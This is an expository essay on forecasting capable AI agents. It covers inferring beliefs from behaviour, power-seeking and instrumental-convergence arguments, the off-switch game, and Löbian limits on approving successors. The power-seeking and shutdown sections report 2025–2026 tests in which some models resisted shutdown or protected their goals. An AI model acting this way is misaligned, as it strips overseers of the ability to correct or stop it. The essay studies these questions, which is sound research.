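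The result depends mainly on how common the new condition was in the old data. Suppose a share *p* of the original patients had been in state 1, with the same recovery rates of 100 and 50 percent. The smallest advantage of treatment 1 would then be *p* − (0.5*p* + 1 − *p*), or 1.5*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* exceeds two-thirds. If 90 percent had been in state 1, treatment 1 would be better by at least 0.35 under every model that fits, and the observer could predict with certainty that the AI would choose it.

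### Weaker assumptions and extra information

The theorem assumes that the AI is grounded, that it always chooses the best option by its own lights, and that the observer knows its utility. Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens in less favourable conditions:

| What the observer can assume | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above | −0.4 | −0.8 |
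| The AI's probabilities are only close to the real ones (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of recovery, which includes at least 90 percent of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The new patients are older and 90 percent are in state 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

In the last case the records give no information about the AI's preference. The figures for older patients are conservative estimates, and the true limits may be less extreme. If the AI notices only differences in utility above some threshold, the observer can't rule anything out until the gap exceeds that threshold.

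The assumption about utility matters most. The figures for an AI with its own idea of recovery come from multiplying P_d(recover, z) by 0.9 and subtracting 1, which never gives a positive number. So even a very close match on real recoveries would not let the observer rule out a treatment without also knowing how often the AI counts a failure as a recovery. Inferring an agent's goals from its choices is also difficult, as the courier's case showed.

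The observer can narrow the range by watching the AI in several settings, for example if the hospital has run experiments on some of the variables that will change. Knowledge of the causes also helps. If both the observer and the AI knew that nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, they could expect people on the second drug to recover at the same rates as the original patients in state 1, and the observer could confidently predict treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range also narrows under a milder assumption, that nothing hidden affects both after allowing for some measured variable.

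### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Some questions about the AI's beliefs remain open even in the original setting. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a patient if it would have had the same expected utility had the patient belonged to a different group, such as another race. Suppose that 60 percent of patients in one group recover. The AI might believe that anywhere from none to all of the group's patients would have recovered had they belonged to the other group, so the difference between that believed rate and the actual one could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always includes zero and has a width of 1. Behaviour alone can therefore never establish that the AI considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair.

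Under the definition used here, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better on the alternative. Treatment 0 helps 40 percent of the original patients, and treatment 1 fails 40 percent. Given only these rates, treatment 1 could harm anywhere from none of the patients, if the two groups don't overlap, to 40 percent, if they are the same people. The records can't show how much the groups overlap because no patient receives both treatments.

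### Agents that succeed in many settings

We can infer little about the medical AI's model of the world from its competence in one setting. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that we can infer much more from competence in enough settings. The proof concerns an agent that comes close to the highest possible expected utility after any of a large set of changes to its environment, which includes fixing any variable, either with certainty or with some probability. For almost all environments, such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The better it does, the more accurate the model has to be, and an optimal agent's model is exact.

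Suppose a doctor moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without first experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability must have learned this too.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. *Math for AI safety* explains the idea using an agent that chooses between two treatments, and it works for Bellot and colleagues' AI as well. Suppose that a patient takes the second drug with probability *q*, and the AI has to choose a treatment without knowing whether they do. For the original patients, treatment 1 is better by 0.2. Under model B, treatment 0 is better by 0.4 for those on the drug. The AI is indifferent when

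0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.4 × q

or when *q* is 1/3. An observer who sees the AI switch at that point can work backwards to the 0.4. Under model A it would never switch. Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal model by repeating this with many different mixtures. The method needs the AI's choices in the new conditions, which the hospital's records didn't include. Someone with access to the AI can obtain them by describing hypothetical patients, although answers in a test don't always match behaviour in use.

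This helps a forecaster who already knows that the AI will do well with the new patients, because he can discard every model that would make it do badly. He could then use a trial of the second drug to predict which treatment the AI will choose. But the hospital may be trying to find out whether the AI will do well with these patients. In a more complicated world, the forecaster also has to work out the best action from the model, and a more capable agent may be better at this than he is. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the rest of the environment, and it assumes a known utility.

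### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that can achieve many goals in one environment. The modeller asks the agent to try an action 100 times and to choose at the start between two targets, at most *k* successes or more than *k*. If the action succeeds 30 percent of the time, a competent agent will choose the higher target when *k* is well below 30 and the lower one when *k* is well above it. The modeller can therefore estimate the probability of success from the value of *k* at which the agent switches.

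Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to some result, *n* the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the modeller's estimate of *P* is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.3, goals have up to 200 steps, and the failure rate is 10 percent, the error is at most about 0.05. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities.

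In a test of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agent mastered longer goals.

The method recovers how the environment really works, because it assumes that the agent succeeds. A forecaster needs to know what the agent believes, which may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that the method also recovers these beliefs if we assume only that the agent acts almost optimally according to them. But success at many goals requires less causal knowledge than success in many environments. An agent can plan perfectly in its own environment without knowing which of two linked variables causes the other. That gap matters only when someone intervenes on one of the variables, and the medical AI faces a change of this kind.

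Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can see only in part. A model can still be recovered from an agent that chooses at random, but it is less accurate. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents that are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and its choices depend only on its current state and goal, it will fall below any fixed standard on some long enough goal. They therefore certify the agent's knowledge one step at a time, such as whether it knows what happens when it submits a checkout form. Outside the certified steps, a model recovered from behaviour may be wrong. Their procedure also takes the true probability of each step as an input, so the certifier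 must already know the part of the world that the agent is being tested on.

### Looking inside the AI, or asking it

An observer could settle what the records leave open by examining the medical AI's internals. They would only need to find out how many patients of types 2, 3 and 5 the AI predicts will recover on each treatment once those patients take the second drug. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment of this kind on a language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match.

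Reading an agent's internals can also reveal knowledge that the agent fails to use well, which methods based on its success may miss. But Richens and colleagues note that researchers usually train a separate program for this, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the agent or in that program. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when a company keeps the model's weights private.

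It is simpler to ask the AI what it believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well a single number, interpreted as a language model's degree of belief, predicts the model's decisions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They inferred the belief from some outputs and used it to predict the others.

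For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. They remained accurate for question types and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their method. The answer to a single question about the probability of the event provided over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the answers together. Less capable models were harder to predict, and many acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the same decision as a bet.

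Greater capability therefore made the models easier to predict here. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, because each decision only required comparing a probability with a threshold, which the observer can do as well as the model. It is also consistent with Bellot and colleagues, whose observer has no evidence about the AI's beliefs in the new setting. Smolin and Wilder obtained such evidence by asking the models about each case they wanted to predict. A model with a reason to mislead the observer might answer differently.

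The model may also not form the belief until it has reasoned about the case. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. Predictions based on a different line of reasoning were usually worse, sometimes much worse. An observer who reads one copy's beliefs before it starts to reason may therefore mispredict another copy.

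### A causal model of an opponent

Language models can also build causal models of other agents. In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model draws a diagram of how its opponent makes decisions. The first version has an arrow from everything the model can observe to the opponent's action. After each round, the model adds an intermediate step that the opponent might have reasoned through, such as estimating the current average in a guessing game. It keeps the two steps that recur most often. To predict the next action, it follows the arrows in order, guided by examples of reasoning that led to earlier correct predictions.

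Cao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, an older model, in a five-player game where each player tries to guess 80 percent of the average guess. The method won 53 percent of rounds on average across opponents, compared with 45 percent for a method based on level-k reasoning. In an auction game where players bid for water, it survived for 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for the level-k method.

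They also added the parts of the method one at a time, against opponents told to reason step by step:

| Version | Average error in predicted guesses (%) | Rounds won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 43.0 | 4 |
| Arrows from observations to action | 30.4 | 19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1 | 51 |
| Full method | 25.3 | 61 |

The simplest diagram accounted for most of the improvement in the forecasts, but the intermediate steps produced the largest rise in wins. Cao and colleagues also gave the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built to a weaker model, LLaMA-3-8B. Its error fell from 76.1 to 45.8 percent, and its share of wins rose from 7 to 31 percent. Building the diagram takes about 97,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per guessing game, and using a finished one takes about 36,000, compared with 25,000 for the level-k method.

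Cao and colleagues caution that the arrows represent dependencies inferred from observation, which they have not verified as causes of the opponent's choices. Two diagrams could fit an opponent's past moves equally well but give different predictions of what it would do under new rules. The tests didn't cover new rules, because the opponents kept playing the games in which the method had learned to predict them.

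## The forecast that capable agents will seek power

Some researchers predict that a sufficiently capable AI system will try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This is the best-known attempt to predict agents more capable than people from rationality alone. The observers of the medical AI knew its goal and had records of how its patients fared, but these researchers have no records for a system that does not exist yet, and they may not know its goal. They rely on the idea that resources and survival help with almost any goal, so they don't need to know which one the system has.

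### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He often used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. It would play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to take over other machines. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to play draughts.

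In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro explained why he expected advanced systems to reason like this. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without being any better off. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, so Omohundro thought it would end up maximising expected utility.

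### Bostrom's three routes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument further in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He was less sure that agents would remove every inconsistency, since this takes effort and an agent may not expect anyone to exploit its mistakes. He also argued for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system far more intelligent than any human could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

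Bostrom still describes three ways to predict what such systems will do. If the designers succeed in giving a system the goal they intended, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copy the system from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. And if we know nothing about its final goal, we can still ask what would help with most goals. Bostrom's answers include survival, an unchanged final goal, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will pursue such things.

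Predictions based on convergent reasons should become more reliable as the agent becomes more capable, because it is more likely to notice what would help it. This is compatible with Vinge's principle, since Bostrom doesn't claim to predict the agent's specific actions. The agent might acquire resources by a method nobody has thought of. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) compares this to predicting that a strong chess program will win, though the chess forecaster knows the program's goal and Bostrom's forecaster doesn't know the agent's.

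Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its own goal so that others will trust its promises. A program with many copies may have little reason to protect each one. An agent with equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by acquiring extra resources. But even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check that it had counted correctly, if it had no better use for them.

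Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a mathematical model to examine whether a powerful agent would leave humanity alone. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that the agent doesn't care what happens in one of them. If the agent can build solar panels there that eventually produce more energy than it used to build them, doing so can't make it worse off, and will help if it can use the energy elsewhere. The agent will trade with the region's inhabitants only while it gains more from trade than from taking what they have. The result depends on the assumption that the agent places no value on the region as it is, which critics of the forecast dispute.

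### Counting goals

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a choice of three final outcomes, and the second leads to only one. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals might draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the first door with probability 3/4.

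*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result about Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. The proof doesn't require the outcomes' values to be independent. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and the outcome behind the second door is best in 6 of them. Swapping its value with each of the other three in turn, in each of those 6 orders, produces the 18 orders in which the first door is better. In general, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, under suitable conditions at least as many rearrangements of any goal's values favour the first action as favour the second.

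In many of these models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives it access to many others. Most rearrangements of the rewards therefore make it best to stay on. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here *V\*(s)* is the total reward that the best plan would earn starting from *s*, and *R(s)* is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state has a power of 2/3 if the agent can either stay in it or move permanently to another, because 2/3 is the average of the larger of two random rewards.

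Even by this definition, the option that gives an agent more power isn't always best. The road to a large junction lets a traveller reach more towns, but a direct road is better if it goes to the town he wants. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of random goals.

The theorem makes "almost any goal" precise and identifies features of an environment that produce the tendency. It also shows that an agent can have a reason to seek power without any human-like desire for it. But it assumes that the agent always acts optimally and can see the full state of a finite environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that changing the agent's settings, such as its reward function, could redirect its choices from a smaller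 set of outcomes to a larger one. The result does not apply to a program that makes the same choice whatever its settings.

### Trained goals are not random draws

Developers try to give AI systems particular goals, so counting every possible goal equally could be very misleading. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that training has made the agent value the outcome behind the second door most, and otherwise knows nothing about its goals. The probability that the agent will choose the first door is then only 0.1 × 3/4, or 0.075. Turner and colleagues accept that designers' intentions matter and that their theorem does not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

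Defenders reply that training can fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This supports the defenders' point that an agent may learn an unintended goal, but the goal was closely related to the intended one, unlike a random draw. Thorstad also argues that such failures should become rarer as systems learn from more varied data. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its search for a cancer cure, and it refused. This shows that the model identified the plan as wrong, but it is only weak evidence of what a more capable system would do given the chance.

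Thorstad's next objection is that the count depends on how we describe the outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it might do something pointless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 300 such states and there are three outcomes outside it, the best outcome lies in Dreamland with probability 300/303, or 0.99. If we accept this calculation, we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we reject it because any sensible agent would regard those states as much the same, we can't rely on a similar count to show that agents will avoid shutdown.

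I think this objection succeeds against the counting argument, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's. His chess robot would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because either would stop it from playing chess. His argument doesn't rely on counting outcomes, but it does assume that the robot wants something it can get only by staying on.

### From a useful thing to a particular choice

An agent may find power useful and still not pursue it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe also has to show that agents will pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom's defenders can answer that an AI system might not care about other people or the law. That is possible, but it depends on what the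 system learned in training, which we can't infer from its rationality alone.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity could close some of those options, for example by leaving them fewer agents to interact with.

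The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the forecast. He says an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. Most real choices aren't like this, because each option makes some things possible and rules out others.

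For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two agents:

| Agent's goal | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
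| Obtain one good outcome (worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A forecaster who has no idea which kind of goal is more common can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

He thinks the forecast is more informative about an agent that has a good chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens. Such control is attractive whatever the agent wants, unless the agent would have to give up a great deal to get it or already expects to do well without it. In a world with many powerful agents, seeking power is riskier and means giving up other things, so the forecast is less informative. One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all of them would accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete control over the toppings. They would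 have to compete for control only if they wanted different toppings and would not give way.

### The off-switch game

Some goals give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. In 2017 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed what they called the off-switch game, in which a robot wants whatever its owner wants but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks that a plan is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying out the plan without asking has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. The robot can also propose the plan and leave the owner free to switch it off. If she always knows what she wants, she will stop the plan only when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her keep the ability to switch it off.

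The result depends on the robot's confidence in its owner. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, the value of waiting for her falls to

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 99 percent sure the plan is good, acting immediately is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it will wait only if she is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In general, the robot defers only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A more capable robot may have less reason to defer, because it can work out more about what she wants and may notice more of her mistakes.

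The game doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot. The robot may be unsure how to win, but it is certain that its goal is to play chess, so its owner's decision to switch it off gives it no information about that goal. The game shows that designers might be able to counteract the drive to survive by giving a system a different kind of goal, and Omohundro's forecast allows for this.

### What would have counted against the forecast

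Omohundro named some behaviours specific enough to test, such as resisting shutdown. But he gave no date and no measure of how advanced a system had to be, and he exempted systems whose designers had counteracted the drives. When a system accepts shutdown, a defender of the forecast can say that it isn't advanced enough or that its designers trained it to comply.

Stockfish is very good at chess, but it has never tried to stop anyone from closing it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University website, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches, so more computing power would not lead it to act in the wider world. This is a good reason not to expect Stockfish to resist shutdown, but it doesn't apply to systems that plan in the wider world. Arbital gives two conditions that would lead a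 system to resist. The system has to know that it runs on a computer someone can switch off, and that being switched off would make its goals harder to achieve. It also has to choose its actions by their consequences across many domains. Researchers can look for both abilities without waiting to see whether the system resists shutdown.

A system would be evidence against the forecast if it had both abilities and a goal that shutdown would frustrate, could easily prevent the shutdown, had not been trained to accept it, and still did nothing. A single case might be a quirk, but if many systems with different designs behaved this way, Omohundro would have been wrong. Developers usually train their models to accept human control, so a model that allows shutdown is only weak evidence against him.

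In tests during 2025 and 2026, some AI models acted to avoid shutdown or to protect their goals. Researchers disagree about whether ambiguous instructions explain this. A model with a task to finish and an unclear instruction about shutdown may have interpreted its instructions as putting the task first. Its behaviour would still partly fit Omohundro's account, since it would be staying on to finish the task. A clear instruction should end the resistance if the cause is a misunderstanding, but may not be enough if the model is more strongly disposed to finish the task than to obey.

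Another possible explanation is inheritance, Bostrom's second route. Language models learn from human writing, which describes many people trying to stay alive and includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model could imitate these without working out that shutdown would affect its goal. It might then resist even when it had nothing left to do, whereas under Omohundro's argument it would have no reason to. The tests support Omohundro's forecast that some capable systems would resist shutdown, but they don't establish that almost all would, or that they would do so for the reason he gave.

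## Approving a successor more capable than its designer

Omohundro's chess robot has reason both to become more intelligent and to keep its goal. So before it rewrites its own program, it has to judge whether the new version will still try to play good chess, even though it can't work out that version's moves. Engineers face much the same decision when they approve the release of an AI system more capable than themselves, because they can't foresee its choices either.

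Soares and Fallenstein (2014) write in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that existing methods could be enough to prove that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They write that an artificial general running a whole war would be much harder to verify, because it would have far more freedom and would come up with strategies its designers had never considered.

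### One argument for every action

A designer usually can't check what its successor would do in every situation because there are far too many, just as a neural network has too many possible inputs to test. Vinge's principle also implies that a designer able to work out all the right choices would already have the ability it hoped to build.

The alternative is to prove that every action the successor takes will meet some standard, but the proof can't depend on what those actions are. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a sorting program always puts lists in order without knowing which lists people will give it. Deep Blue's programmers had a less formal argument of this kind, based on knowing how the program searched the game tree, as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) uses the same term for reasoning about a successor more capable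 than oneself.

If a design lets an agent approve a more capable successor built to the same design, that successor can approve its own successor, and so on. Researchers call such agents tiling agents, because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. A safeguard that doesn't tile may last only until the agent can edit its own program.

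### What the designer has to prove

Suppose that a program controls a chemical plant and is considering a replacement that can find better ways to run it. An action counts as safe if it keeps the pressure below a limit. The designer acts only if it can prove that its action is safe in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. The successor will follow the same rule, but it can find longer and cleverer proofs. To approve it, the designer might argue as follows:

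1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The designer can establish line 1 by reading the successor's program. To establish line 2, it has to prove in T that T's proofs can be trusted, because although it already relies on T for its own decisions, it acts only on proofs.

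A theorem published by Martin Löb in 1955 prevents this. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. This holds for any theory of the usual kind with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. T can therefore prove "if T proves that opening a certain valve is safe, then opening it is safe" only if T can already prove that opening the valve is safe. To prove line 2 in general, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including one that bursts the pipes. If T could prove that its proofs are reliable on every subject, it would also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent T can't do so.

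Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence L: "if T proves L, then opening the valve is safe". Suppose that T proves line 2 for the valve. If T proved L, it would also prove that it had proved L, because checking a proof is mechanical, and from these two facts it would prove that opening the valve is safe. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves that opening the valve is safe". Adding line 2 gives "if T proves L, then opening the valve is safe", which is L. T has now proved L, so it also proves that opening the valve is safe, without using any facts about the valve.

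This does not depend on the successor's greater ability, since the designer could not use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. The designer could still check the successor's proofs one at a time, because it accepts a proof in T that the valve is safe. Vinge's principle rules that out as a way of approving the successor in advance.

### Weaker theories for later generations

The designer can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A designer using T₃ can prove line 2 for T₂, so it can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. After three replacements, the plant's program has only ordinary arithmetic, and it can approve another successor only if that one uses a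 weaker theory still. Starting from T₁₀₀ only postpones the problem. Yudkowsky writes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems.

Later successors can prove less than their predecessors, although they were meant to be improvements. As a contrived example, imagine a machine that searches forever for a contradiction in T₀ and bursts a pipe if it finds one. T₁ assumes that everything T₀ proves is true, and a contradiction can't be true, so T₁ proves that the machine is harmless. T₀ cannot prove this, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. The last successor would therefore refuse to switch on a machine that its predecessor knew to be harmless.

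### Repairs and their costs

Letting agents assume that their own proofs are reliable leads to bad decisions as well as contradictions. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button, no matter which day. It reasons that its successor has the same goal and acts only on proofs that the button will get pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

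Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named the Löbian obstacle in 2013, showed that the list of weakening theories can be infinite. In their list, each theory includes the statement that the next one is reliable unless the theory's own position in the list encodes a proof that standard set theory is contradictory. A mechanical calculation within each theory can rule this out for its own position, so an agent using that theory can approve a successor that uses the next one. No theory in the list can rule it out for every position, which keeps Löb's theorem from applying. The agents never run out of theories, but every successor still has a weaker theory than its designer, and the condition about set theory is irrelevant to running a plant. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that this only partly solved the problem.

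Another repair, which Fallenstein worked on, keeps a single theory and adds an unspecified number κ. The designer proves that the plant will stay safe for κ more steps, and it can rely on a successor's proof of the same claim after lowering κ by one. Because κ has no stated value, every generation can do this in the same theory. However, the guarantee covers an unspecified number of steps instead of all time. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) extended work of this kind to environments with a particular causal structure. The agent must be able to prove that its environment has the right properties, which is hard to do outside a mathematical model.

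*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) has the designer prove that a proof of safety will exist for each of the successor's actions, rather than that the actions will be safe. This is easy because the successor acts only when it has such a proof, and line 2 is no longer needed. The designer still can't conclude that the plant will be safe. Someone outside who believes that T is reliable has to draw that conclusion.

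A system could also attach a proof to every change it makes to itself. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in program verification and language models makes this idea worth reviving. If a checker that the system can't alter examines each proof, the system never has to prove in T that T itself is sound. The checker can be much less capable than the system, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. But the system can never adopt a stronger theory or a better checker, and every change needs its own proof.

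### From proof to probability

*New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work there by Fallenstein and Soares, concedes that real agents are unlikely to act entirely on proofs, but defends proof as the best formal model then available of reasoning about a successor in the abstract. The usual expected-utility calculation could not replace it, because that calculation assumes the designer can work out what the successor will do.

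The designer might avoid the problem by giving line 2 a high probability instead of proving it. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but self-reference still causes trouble. One example is the sentence "the designer gives this sentence a probability below 1". If the designer does so, the sentence is true, and a designer that knew its own probabilities exactly would be certain of it, which is a contradiction. Paul Christiano and colleagues found in 2013 that a tiny amount of uncertainty about those probabilities removes the contradiction. A designer that gives a claim a probability of 0.7 can be certain that this probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701, or within any narrower range around 0.7, without being certain that it is exactly 0.7. But no real computer could run the resulting system, and Soares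 and Fallenstein reported that many of the obstacles carried over into early probabilistic logics.

Demski has since given up on the approach based on Löb's theorem. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he writes that probabilistic results look strong enough and that their solutions are less suspicious. He also rejects results that depend on reflective oracles, because an agent that can look up everything its successor will do can easily trust it.

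An agent that maximises expected utility may still want to change its successors. Demski and colleagues use a case in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying would only lose the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could edit itself before the toss, it would force its later self to pay. They therefore study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which judges each action by the agent's initial beliefs, so the later self pays without being forced.

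They then ask whether such an agent would ever prefer forcing a future choice to leaving it open. Suppose that option A is worth 7 and option B is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Forcing A now is worth 7. A successor that finds out what B is worth before choosing will get 10 half the time and 7 the other half, or 8.5 on average. If it picks the worse option with probability *e*, leaving the choice to it is worth

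0.5 × (10 − 3e) + 0.5 × (7 − 7e) = 8.5 − 5e

so the designer should leave the choice open if *e* is below 0.3. This resembles the off-switch game, with the designer deferring to its successor instead of the robot deferring to its owner. Demski and colleagues likewise hope that the same mathematics will eventually describe when an AI system would leave human decisions alone.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the agent never strictly prefers to force a choice. The agent must know that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but it need not know what that self will choose. Each self-modification may force only one future choice, and forcing it must be worth the same as the later self making that choice freely. The agent's choices must also not interfere with each other. The most demanding condition is that the agent's estimate of how well its later self will choose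 must be at least as high as the value of the best combination of choices it could name now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and admit that this condition almost violates Vinge's principle.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, from a personal research site, relaxes that condition. If the agent can misjudge the value of the later choice by up to ε, it will never prefer a self-modification by more than ε. The guarantee is full only if learning shrinks the error to zero for all possible self-modifications together. The original theorem also assumed that self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work as intended. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), his next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the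 agent's computation.

These results mostly concern an agent's trust in versions of itself. MATS's page *Abram Demski* describes a 2026 project that studies trust between people and AI using logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner hasn't had time to settle. One such reasoner represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and the goal is to work out when the first should trust the second. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski was still narrowing down what his next theorem should be.

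### Tests and track records

Most designers never attempt such a proof. Companies approve new software because it passed its tests and earlier versions worked, and people hire surgeons more skilled than themselves based on the surgeons' records. Critics of the work on Löb's theorem reply, as CSER did about the halting problem, that a limit on general methods of proof may not matter for the particular systems people build.

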